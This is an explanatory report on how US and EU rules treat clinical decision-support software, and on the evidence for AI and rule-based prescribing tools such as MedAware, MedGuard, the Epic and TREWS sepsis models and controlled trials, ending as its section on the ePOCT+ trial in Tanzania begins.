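Judging by the review panels, tools that suggest insulin doses make up at most about 0.9% of the list. The FDA's category of "insulin therapy adjustment devices" belongs to its regulations on clinical chemistry and toxicology, and Alshahrani counts nine entries under the clinical chemistry panel and five under clinical toxicology. Some of those 14 are laboratory equipment. Dosing software in general could make up a larger share, because other panels may have reviewed tools for other drugs.

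One such device, DreaMed Advisor Pro, collects a patient's glucose readings, insulin records and meal data and recommends changes in insulin treatment to the doctor, according to the FDA filing that Innolitics reproduces. The FDA's *TPLC* database also has a class for calculators that suggest insulin doses from continuous glucose readings.

A search for AI can easily miss older dosing software. beudamed's *510k predicate finder* shows that the FDA cleared the insulin programs EndoTool and Glucommander Plus in 2006 and GlucoCare in 2008. The FDA says its AI list is incomplete. It compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, so whether a dosing program appears may depend on how its maker described it. The Jerusalem Post's *DreaMed wins FDA clearance for AI insulin recommendation technology* called Advisor Pro "artificial intelligence-powered",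 but another company might describe similar software as a control algorithm.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) also suggests that few listed devices advise on treatment. It reports registered trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials concerned treatment guidance. This evidence is weak because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries and probably missed some trials.

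### The four criteria for exemption

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not binding. To qualify as non-device decision support, which needs no FDA clearance, software must meet all four criteria:

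1. It does not analyse a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

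The first two criteria concern inputs. An INR of 2.4 in the woman's record is medical information, which software may use, but the optical or electrical signal from which a laboratory machine calculated that value is not medical information. A single laboratory glucose result is also information, while a stream of readings from a sensor under the skin is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between information and patterns.

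The fourth criterion requires the most from a developer. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who it is for, which inputs it needs, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data used. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion however well the developer documents it, because the doctor won't have time to check its suggestions. The FDA is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, and expects it to be worse under time pressure.

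Developers generally decide for themselves whether their software meets the criteria for exemption. If it does, they don't have to submit anything to the FDA, so there is no list of exempt products to compare with the list of cleared ones.

### Tools that give one recommendation

Before 2026, the FDA normally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, even if a doctor had to approve the recommendation. A tool could be exempt if it listed three antibiotics, but not if it named the best one. This gave developers a reason to add options that doctors would not reasonably choose.

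The January 2026 guidance relaxes this. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements. The software is still not exempt by law, and the FDA could reverse this policy without a new act of Congress.

Several of the FDA's examples resemble tools that guide prescribing. One predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, roughly as the PREVENT equations do. Another recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

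Vancomycin dosing software is a less certain case. It uses ordinary blood levels, and a pharmacist can check the calculation. It also resembles another of the FDA's examples, a program that uses daily blood tests to suggest intravenous fluids. But the fluids program offers several options, whereas dosing software often gives one number. And if a patient has several vancomycin levels in a day, the FDA might consider them a pattern, as it does repeated tests over 24 hours for troponin, a sign of heart damage.

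### Four prescribing tools under the criteria

The warning about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole easily meets the criteria. It uses two drug names from the record, it warns a doctor, and the doctor can look up the interaction. The FDA lists interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software and says they should link to an up-to-date source, such as the drug's official label. Penn Medicine's version is harder to classify because it was almost impossible to override, so it arguably directed the doctor's judgement.

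The FDA also exempts order sets if they follow evidence and clinicians can choose from them. One of its examples is a list of tests and treatments for adults with symptoms of pneumonia. Its examples don't cover order sets with boxes already ticked, but these are probably exempt too, because the doctor can untick the boxes and consult the guideline behind them.

The FDA classifies a sepsis predictor as a device if it raises an alarm, because the alarm gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision, so the software fails the third and fourth criteria for exemption. This applies to both neural networks and hand-written rules that combine temperature, heart rate and white-cell count.

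In practice, hospitals have used risk models from their EHR suppliers without FDA clearance. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) states that Epic reportedly had about 20 predictive algorithms and that the FDA did not regulate such applications. A hospital's sepsis alarm may be missing from the FDA's list even if the FDA considers such alarms devices.

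Whether a language model that suggests an antibiotic is exempt depends on its design and use. The woman's doctor might give it her notes and ask what to prescribe. Notes and laboratory results are acceptable inputs, but the model fails the first criterion if it also reads her chest X-ray. It fails the fourth if she has septic shock and needs an antibiotic within the hour. It fails the third if she asks the model herself, because she isn't a health professional.

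Suppose instead the question comes from her doctor, isn't urgent and involves only text. The model could qualify if it lists suitable antibiotics, cites the guideline for each and shows which facts about her it used, and if its developer has described the training data and test results. If it answers only "cephalexin", it probably doesn't qualify. The policy on single recommendations may not cover that answer, because several antibiotics might suit a patient with a urinary infection who takes warfarin.

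Language models pose a further difficulty for the fourth criterion because they can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how they arrived at their answer. The doctor can check whether the cited guideline supports the drug, which may be enough in law, but can't check why the model recommended that drug over another.

According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a language model as of September 2026, although it has asked for public comments on how to regulate such devices. Any doctor who used a language model to choose a drug before then was using software that the FDA had not reviewed as a device.

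### Learned logic does not decide the result

The criteria don't mention machine learning. The table pairs examples of similar software that the FDA's guidance treats differently. The left-hand column includes both exempt tools and tools for which the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements.

| Not under active FDA oversight | Under FDA oversight | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote | Urgency and a specific directive |
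| Predicts future cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data | Type of input |
| Suggests next steps from laboratory glucose results | Checks sensor readings every 30 minutes for low glucose | Type of input and urgency |

A programmer could write the rules by hand for any tool in the right-hand column, except perhaps the one that analyses spectroscopy data. The glucose monitor might need only one condition, such as "if the reading is below 70, notify the doctor". An app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrates and a glucose reading is also a device, even though the patient could do the arithmetic on paper.

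Whether a program is exempt can also depend solely on what it discloses. The FDA describes two programs that rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The one for chemotherapy is exempt because it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The one for depression does neither, so it is a device.

Another example is an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device because the developer doesn't properly disclose the inputs, the validation data or the variables that influenced each recommendation. Training on cases doesn't by itself make software a device, since the FDA mentions machine learning, along with expert panels and statistical modelling, as an approach that a developer of exempt software might describe.

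The exemption's criteria are probably harder for machine learning to meet in practice, so they favour simple logic even though they don't require it. A developer can explain the warfarin rule in one sentence, but it is much harder to explain which of 500 variables led a boosted-tree model to recommend a drug, and the explanation may not mean much to a doctor.

### The American certification rule

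A different federal rule does classify decision support by where its logic comes from. In its 2024 HTI-1 rule, ONC, the health IT office that certifies EHRs, divided decision support into two kinds. Predictive decision support uses a model that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. Evidence-based decision support covers other tools that clinicians see during care, such as a reminder that follows a guideline.

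The predictive category is about as broad as "predictive AI" in the hospital survey, so it includes regression models such as PREVENT. A hand-written rule that reminds clinicians to check the INR would count as evidence-based.

From January 2025, suppliers of certified EHRs had to let users see 13 facts about each evidence-based tool they provided and 31 about each predictive one, including how it was trained and validated and on what data. These disclosures could help a hospital's chief information officer tell fitted models from hand-written rules, though not necessarily regression from machine learning. Under the rule, EHR suppliers have much less responsibility for models that a hospital builds itself or buys from another company.

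To reduce the burden on suppliers, ONC proposed in December 2025 to remove the requirements for these "model card" disclosures. The final rule of October 2026 removed fewer certification criteria than proposed, so some of the disclosures may still be required.

### Prescribing software in the European Union

Much more prescribing software counts as a medical device in the European Union than in the United States. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Philips program for intensive care and anaesthesia that used patients' data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that software that does this is a medical device, even though it doesn't act in or on the body. A warfarin warning that uses a patient's record is therefore likely to be part of a medical device in the EU but not in the United States.

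Current EU device law puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent body normally has to assess products in these classes before sale. Many older products can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions.

The AI Act adds a second test, which does depend on the method. An AI system that is itself a medical device and needs an independent assessment counts as high-risk, and its maker has further duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Commission's guidelines probably don't count simple hand-written rules as AI, so an interaction checker built on them would be a device but not high-risk AI. A neural network that recommends antibiotics would probably be both.

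An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these extra duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European device law applies to prescribing software in mostly the same way whether its logic was hand-written or learned.

### How often doctors use cleared devices

Authorisation allows a company to sell a device, but the device may have no customers. Insurance claims come closer to measuring use. For example, a clinic that examines a diabetic patient's retina with AI can bill the insurer under code 92229, and researchers can count those claims.

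Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for 32 codes that cover 16 AI procedures. Their counts add up to about 91,500 claims, or roughly eight in every million. An analysis of coronary arteries from CT scans accounted for 67,306 claims and the retinal examination for 15,097. Twelve of the 16 procedures had fewer than 1,000 claims each. By the end of that period, the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices.

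Later studies found rapid growth from a very low level. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covered about 16 million adults with commercial insurance. Use of the tracked AI services rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but only 8,272 patients, about one in 1,900, received one over the whole period. Three-quarters of the services were the same coronary analysis.

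Use was higher in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by a law and consulting firm, counted 2,582 patients who received AI-enabled care in 2018 and 104,769 in 2023, or about 0.16% of the roughly 66 million people in Medicare. A Mayo Clinic trial of AI for electrocardiograms may have inflated the 2023 figure, since more than 15,000 of the patients lived in Minnesota, where the clinic is based.

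Researchers also have to decide whether to count all the claims that doctors submit or only those that insurers pay. Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, reports that radiologists billed Medicare for 53,586 AI services in 2023 and that Medicare paid for 17,014, or 32%.

Current use is presumably much higher than these figures, which all end in 2023. Nearly half of the entries on the FDA's list are newer than that. There are also more billing codes now, and Serif Health, a company that sells data on healthcare prices, tracks 21 groups of AI procedures with 48 codes.

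Even for 2023, claims show only a small part of AI device use. Wu and colleagues left out codes that also cover devices without AI, which excludes most AI for mammograms and continuous glucose monitors. Hospitals often can't bill separately for AI built into a scanner, and they pay for their EHR's models as part of a subscription. By 2025, 55% of hospitals reported using AI to help interpret images, so AI is clearly more common in radiology than eight claims per million suggests.

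### Clearances as a measure of prescribing

These counts can be a poor guide to prescribing. Software that doses insulin, for example, could seem almost unused or very common, depending on the source. Wu and colleagues found one claim for autonomous insulin dosing, under a code that applied to a product called d-Nav and was only five months old when their data ended. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of people were using automated insulin pumps, which need FDA authorisation but don't fall under this code.

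The number of clearances overstates how much diagnostic AI is used. It includes new versions of the same product, devices that hardly anyone has bought, and scanners whose AI has no direct role in a diagnosis. Insurance claims understate use, so actual use must lie somewhere between a few procedures and the more than a thousand devices on the list.

For prescribing, the omissions from the FDA's list are the larger problem. Interaction alerts and order sets are exempt, and most risk scores get no active oversight. The list also has no language models, so clinicians' use of OpenEvidence for treatment questions would not appear there or in the claims studies. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the devices that the FDA regulates as a subset of the AI in health care.

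Insurance data could still help measure AI's indirect influence on prescribing. The database that Wu and colleagues used also contains pharmacy claims, so researchers could compare how often patients started a statin after an AI analysis of their coronary arteries with how often similar patients did after an ordinary scan. The claims studies described here did not make that comparison.

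## Machine-learning tools observed in routine care

Researchers have built many machine-learning models to catch prescribing errors but have observed few of them in use on real orders. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for medication error detection*, searched three databases for studies published between January 2015 and April 2025. They found 22 studies of machine learning in the narrow sense, which excludes ordinary regression, and 15 of these dealt with prescribing errors.

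Only four of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers collected the data as care went on. Two concerned errors in giving drugs, such as picking up the wrong vial, and a third covered several kinds of error in one neonatal unit. The fourth tested MedAware, a commercial Israeli system, and seems to be the only one in which doctors received warnings about their own prescriptions during ordinary ward work. Five other studies took place in simulated settings. The only study of a language model used 18 invented cases.

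The review is incomplete because it omits two earlier reports on a Taiwanese system that doctors were already using. But an older review, *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), had similar findings. It identified ten studies of AI for improving hospital drug alerts, and the hospital had put the model into practice in only two of them. One studied MedAware again, and the other studied a Korean system for children's outpatient prescriptions, which cut alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month but missed about one in five errors.

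One reason so few models reach the wards may be that errors are rare. Hêche and colleagues list a Japanese model that predicted which prednisolone doses would need correcting. It found 95% of them, but only 1.3% of its warnings were right, so a pharmacist would have to read about 77 warnings to find one such dose.

### How outlier detection works

MedAware uses outlier detection, which looks for new orders that don't fit the pattern of doctors' past orders. Hand-written rules instead describe orders that somebody considers dangerous.

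Suppose a doctor has the wrong chart open and orders glipizide, a diabetes drug, for a man without diabetes. The dose is normal and he takes nothing that interacts with it, so the usual alerts don't appear. An outlier system could catch the mistake in four steps:

1. It goes through years of records and learns which patients receive each drug. Nearly all patients on glipizide have a diagnosis of diabetes, high glucose readings or another diabetes drug.
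2. When the new order arrives, it looks for these features in the man's record and finds none.
3. It estimates how unusual the order is. If 5 of 50,000 earlier patients without these features received glipizide, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. (These numbers are invented, and a real system weighs many features at once.)
4. If the estimate is below a set threshold, it warns the doctor.

The system can also repeat the check whenever the patient's record changes. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure may no longer suit a patient whose blood pressure has dropped since the morning.

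Outlier detection has two weaknesses. It can flag an unusual order that is right, for example because the patient has a rare disease, and it can miss a mistake that is common. If doctors at a hospital have often given trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to patients on warfarin, a model trained on their orders may not flag the combination, while the hand-written interaction rule still will. Outlier detection therefore makes more sense as an addition to rules than as a replacement, and the Israeli hospital used it that way.

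### MedAware compared with the older rules

*Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events* (2019) covered one internal medicine ward at Sheba Medical Center, near Tel Aviv, for 16 months. According to Graafsma and colleagues, the system first ran silently for several months, and doctors saw its alerts only once its performance was acceptable. The ward's own staff judged whether each alert was valid.

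Graafsma and colleagues compare the results with figures for the hospital's older rule-based system. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| | Older rules | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered an alert | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| Alerts that were clinically relevant | 16% | 85% |
| Alerts that changed practice | 5.3% | 43% |
| Changes per 1,000 orders | about 20 | about 1.7 |

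A MedAware alert was about eight times as likely to lead to a prescribing change as an alert from the older rule-based system. But the rule-based system produced so many more alerts that it still led to more than eleven times as many changes per 1,000 orders. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 article that includes Sheba as a case study, wrongly states that MedAware "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes" as the older system. The figure of eight is for changes per alert, not total changes.

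The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the table. The figures of 37.1% and 5.3% match those in *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients* (Zenziper Straichman, Kurnik and colleagues, 2017), which covered 390,841 prescriptions in 18 departments in 2013. MedAware ran on a single ward some years later, apparently in the same hospital but with different doctors and patients. The ward's doctors also knew they were testing a new system, which may have made them more willing to respond.

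MedAware prompted few changes. It generated alerts for 0.4% of the ward's 78,017 medication orders, or about 310 alerts, and 43% of those led to changes, which is about 134 changes, or two a week. Some of these may have prevented serious harm. The rules were running too, so they presumably had not prompted these changes. Sixty percent of the alerts came after the hospital had dispensed the drug, when the patient's condition changed. The older system did not monitor for this, so this monitoring may be the more useful part of the product.

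Evidence from the United States is weaker. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a study that ran MedAware on old records from two Boston medical centres. The system generated 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have produced, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid. No doctor saw the alerts, so they changed no orders.

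The available evidence on live use at Ballad Health, an American hospital group, is a press release in which MedAware announced that Ballad's pharmacists act on more than 70% of the risks its software identifies. "Acting" could mean anything from opening the chart to stopping the drug, so this percentage isn't comparable with the 43% at Sheba.

### Drugs without a matching diagnosis

MedGuard, the Taiwanese system, looks for a narrower problem, a drug that nothing in the patient's record explains. Its developers analysed 1.3 billion prescriptions from Taiwan's national insurance database to find which drugs and diagnoses occur together more often than by chance. They stored the accepted pairs in a table. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks whether the table links it to one of the patient's diagnoses or other drugs. The learning therefore happens in advance, and at the moment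 of prescribing the program works much like an interaction checker, except that an algorithm compiled its list.

Liu and colleagues followed 44 doctors in the outpatient clinics of one hospital throughout 2023. The doctors wrote 438,558 prescriptions, MedGuard flagged 10,006 of them, and the doctors accepted its advice on 5,658, or 57%.

However, doctors who accepted the advice seem rarely to have changed the drug. Each alert suggested diagnoses that would explain the prescription, and a doctor accepted by adding one to the record. If a patient was taking amlodipine with no recorded reason, for example, the doctor could click on "hypertension" and prescribe the amlodipine as planned. The study's tally of adjusted diagnoses includes all 5,681 accepted suggestions. Liu and colleagues write that acceptance led to added diagnoses or adjusted prescriptions, but they don't count the two separately.

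An earlier study of MedGuard reported accepted alerts and changed prescriptions separately. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the software flagged 3.12% of prescriptions, doctors accepted 48.88% of the alerts, and 28.08% of the accepted alerts led to a changed prescription. Multiplying these rates gives about 4 changed prescriptions per 1,000. The newer version may well have led to fewer changes, because it gave doctors an easy way to resolve an alert without changing the drug.

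A more complete record is still useful, because hand-written rules can use the added diagnoses too. But a doctor in a hurry might add a plausible diagnosis just to clear the alert, which would make the record worse.

Acceptance ranged from 97% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology. Rheumatologists often give omeprazole to protect the stomach of a patient on steroids, and MedGuard kept suggesting that the patient had reflux or an ulcer. Acceptance also fell during the year, from 72% to 51%. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors had learned to avoid the obvious omissions, leaving mostly borderline cases. Doctors may also have been tiring of the alerts, or those who joined later may have been less keen. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations. At least one author is affiliated with AESOP Technology, which developed MedGuard.

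### Rules and machine learning in one system

Researchers in Seoul combined rules and machine learning in a system that checks anticoagulants, which are blood-thinning drugs such as warfarin. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its tests at three South Korean hospitals.

The system collects new prescriptions every hour and runs two checks on each. The first consists of 44 rules about the patient, such as the right dose for a given kidney function, and 1,129 rules about interacting drugs. The second is a boosted-tree model that estimates the probability that a pharmacist would need to intervene. The researchers trained it on 75,200 prescriptions from 2020, including 812 in which pharmacists had intervened.

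If any rule applies, the system gives the prescription a risk of 1, whatever the model estimates. Otherwise, it uses the model's estimate. The model can therefore add alerts but not remove them. If the woman on warfarin receives an antibiotic on the interaction list, her prescription goes to the top of the pharmacist's screen. If she were instead taking a newer anticoagulant at a dose that broke no rule but was unusual for her age and test results, only the model could flag it.

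Pharmacists at each hospital checked every anticoagulant prescription on certain days, so that the researchers could see what the system had missed.

| Hospital | Prescriptions | Alerts | Alerts involving a rule | Alerts from the model alone | Pharmacist interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 88 | 67 | 21 | 12 |
| B | 966 | 310 | 199 | 111 | 82 |
| C, first period | 417 | 117 | 108 | 9 | 22 |
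| C, second period | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1,880 | 522 | 381 | 141 | 120 |

Rules contributed to 73% of the alerts, and the model alone produced the other 27%. Most of the model-only alerts came from hospital B, where many laboratory results were missing. Jeong and colleagues think the missing data probably explain the model's larger share there. A missing blood test can be a real problem for a patient on an anticoagulant, but a hand-written rule could also flag the missing test.

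The system flagged all 120 prescriptions that needed an intervention. This is encouraging, but it also flagged more than a quarter of all prescriptions, and each test lasted only one to five days. A system that misses 2% of such cases on average would have about a 9% chance of catching all 120. Jeong and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 the model found without the rules, so we can't tell how much machine learning added. They also didn't measure whether patients had fewer bleeds or clots.

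The results from the three countries look quite different when the unit is 1,000 prescriptions and not the alert:

| System | Flagged per 1,000 | Responses per 1,000 | What counted as a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAware | 4 | 1.7 | A later order changed |
| MedGuard | 23 | 13 | The doctor accepted a suggestion, usually a diagnosis |
| Seoul hybrid | 278 | 64 | A pharmacist intervened |

The Seoul figure is high partly because anticoagulants are hard to dose, and the rules probably account for most of it. In Taiwan, a "prescription" lists nearly three drugs on average, so the rate per drug is lower. None of these studies supports a figure above a few changed orders per 1,000 for machine learning alone.

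### From a sepsis alert to an antibiotic

Machine learning may influence more prescriptions indirectly, by warning that a patient is getting worse. The main example is sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Patients with sepsis need antibiotics quickly, and many American hospitals use software to look for early signs of it.

Suppose the woman with the urinary infection is on a ward and her heart rate and white-cell count begin to rise. A model periodically recalculates her sepsis risk and alerts her nurse when the score passes a threshold. The nurse calls the doctor, who examines her, orders blood cultures and signs the order for the antibiotic preselected in the sepsis order set. The model may have determined when she got the antibiotic, but it didn't choose the drug.

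In many cases the doctor would have ordered the antibiotic anyway, an hour later or even at the same time. The alert then changes the timing of a prescription and not its existence. A false alarm can do the opposite and produce an antibiotic order for a patient who needed none. Take 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis, and a model that flags 80% of those 30 and 10% of everyone else. It will raise 24 correct alerts and 97 false ones. If doctors gave antibiotics after one in ten of the false alarms, that would be about ten prescriptions that existed only because of the software. (All of these numbers are invented.)

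### Epic's first sepsis model

The best-known sepsis model is Epic's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients. That makes it a large statistical risk score rather than machine learning by the narrow definition, although people often cite its failure as a failure of AI.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this version on 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC, the usual measure for such models, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, and random guessing would give 0.5. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The most important result for prescribing concerns patients with sepsis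 whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, because an alert had the best chance of changing their orders. The model flagged only 183 such patients, or 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about when sepsis begins. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used imprecise billing codes to define sepsis. Later studies mostly supported Michigan's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from more than 900,000 patients and found 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

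The model also seems to have relied partly on what doctors had already noticed. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports another study, of 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 53%, hardly better than chance, when the researchers used only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A blood culture usually means the doctor already suspects a serious infection, so a warning after that point comes too late to have prompted the antibiotic.

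The method used to score a sepsis model can hide how late its alerts come. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate each patient as a whole, for instance by the highest score during the stay. An alert on day five then counts as a success even if treatment began on day two. In one set of 145,885 hospital encounters, 41% of the patients with sepsis had an alert from the first version of Epic's sepsis model at some point. Only 14.7% had one within the six-hour window that mattered, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

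### The Johns Hopkins results

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported much better results in 2022 for their own machine-learning system, TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. It identified 82% of sepsis cases. Doctors or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, an unusually high share, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours earlier than for other patients with sepsis. In a related analysis of 6,877 patients whose alert came before any antibiotic, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert was confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

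TREWS was probably a better detector than Epic's first model, but the two groups of researchers measured different things. The Michigan team tested whether Epic's score found patients in time. The Hopkins team studied only patients who had a TREWS alert, and compared those whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians didn't. A doctor is likely to confirm an alert sooner when the infection is obvious, and would probably have treated such a patient sooner even without the software. The researchers adjusted for the patient's condition, but they couldn't adjust for everything a doctor sees at the bedside, so the 1.85 hours probably overstates the alert's effect. Some of the Hopkins researchers also had a financial interest, because the university had licensed the technology to a company founded by the project's leader.

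A comparison of whole periods avoids this problem because it includes the patients whose alerts nobody answered. In one group of emergency departments, nurses began receiving alerts from a supplier's sepsis model. The mean time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 minutes to 102, a difference that could just about be due to chance. Other changes in care between the two periods may also have contributed. The ten-minute difference is much smaller than 1.85 hours, but the models and hospitals also differed.

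### Newer versions

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are machine learning by any definition, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. Many hospitals may therefore have moved from a regression to machine learning through an upgrade, with little change in what their nurses saw on screen.

The new version is clearly better at ranking patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It still produced many alerts, and most were false alarms because sepsis is rare enough that even a good model flags more patients without it than with it. The model's inputs include drugs that the patient has already received, so its scores may still partly reflect the doctors' own suspicions.

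Other current models also rank patients accurately at hospitals that did not build them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's health system developed, on 205,005 visits to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The visits were from 2020 and 2021, so the study tested the model's predictions, not how doctors used them.

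The old finding that Epic's sepsis model performs poorly no longer describes the current software. But the newer studies mostly measure prediction, and a higher AUROC can't be used to work out how many antibiotic orders came earlier or how many patients received an antibiotic because of a false alarm. That would require a comparison with patients whose doctors got no alert.

### Hospitals that publish nothing

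The published studies come from a small and probably unusual group of hospitals. More than half of the 22 studies in Hêche and colleagues' review took place at a single centre, often a university hospital with its own informatics researchers. A small hospital that starts using the same model may have no one to choose the threshold or train the nurses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

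Failures are especially likely to go unreported. A hospital that buys an alert system, finds that doctors ignore it and turns it off after six months has little reason to write a paper, and the supplier has even less. Suppose 20 hospitals try a tool, doctors at 17 of them act on 5% of its alerts, and doctors at the other three act on 45%. If only those three publish, readers will think 45% is typical, although the average across all 20 is 11%. Epic's first sepsis model is an exception because so many hospitals had it that independent researchers could test it without the company's help. Few people outside the companies can test MedAware or MedGuard this way.

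EHR suppliers could fill some of this gap. They can presumably see which customers have switched a model on or off, and how often an order follows an alert.

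## Trials of decision support in prescribing

A hospital can count how often doctors accept an alert, but it can't observe what they would have ordered without one. A controlled trial estimates this by giving the tool to some doctors and not to others. If doctors are assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so the orders of the group without the tool show roughly what the other group would have ordered without it. The difference between the groups' orders estimates the third level of dependence, at which the software's output changes the order.

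Suppose doctors without a tool prescribe an antibiotic to 500 of 1,000 patients, and doctors with it prescribe one to 450 of 1,000. The tool has then prevented a net total of about 50 prescriptions. It may have changed more than 50 decisions, because preventing 80 prescriptions and causing 30 would give the same result. A trial measures the net change, so at least that many orders depended on the tool. The studies of MedAware and most studies of sepsis models had no randomised comparison, so they can't establish even this minimum.

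### The average effect of decision support

A 2020 meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues in the *BMJ* pooled 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients. Most of the trials tested reminders and advice that followed hand-written rules. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the intended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The intended care could be a drug, a vaccination or a test, so the figure isn't specific to prescribing.

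Suppose 100 patients ought to receive a certain drug, and 50 of them would get it from doctors who had no reminder. With a reminder, about 56 get it. The software may have displayed its advice for all 100 patients, but it made a difference to only six. Fifty would have received the drug anyway, and 44 still don't receive it. If such patients account for a tenth of a clinic's prescribing decisions, the reminder changes about 6 decisions in every 1,000. (The 50 and the tenth are invented.)

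The improvement varied widely between trials, ranging from 10 to 62 points in the most successful quarter. Gains were larger where few patients had been getting the intended care, but Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Health targets, such as blood-pressure control, improved less than care did.

In their 2025 review of decision support for antibiotics, Bosetti and colleagues still relied on Kwan's estimate for the general effect of decision support. They note that a 2010 review found an improvement of less than 5%, so ten years of newer systems seem to have made little difference. For antibiotics alone, they cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which hospital patients were 1.49 times as likely to get appropriate treatment with decision support. If half the patients would otherwise have been treated appropriately, about 75 in 100 would be with decision support, a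 far larger gain than Kwan's. But the studies were of poor quality overall, and the results of the better ones were compatible with anything from a slight decrease in appropriate treatment to more than a doubling.

Some trials fail because doctors don't use the tool. Bosetti and colleagues describe the COMPASS trial, in which hospital doctors used a program for antibiotic prescribing in only one in four admissions that involved an antibiotic, and it did not reduce patients' exposure to these drugs. The doctors complained that the program took extra time, although in a timed test on written cases it generally took no longer than ordinary order entry. The trial is therefore better evidence about uptake than about the quality of the program's advice.

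### ePOCT+ in Tanzania

ePOCT+, an algorithm that experts wrote by hand, produced one of the largest effects in any trial of prescribing software. It runs on a tablet and guides health workers through a consultation with a sick child. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 20 of 40 primary care facilities in Tanzania to receive ePOCT+.

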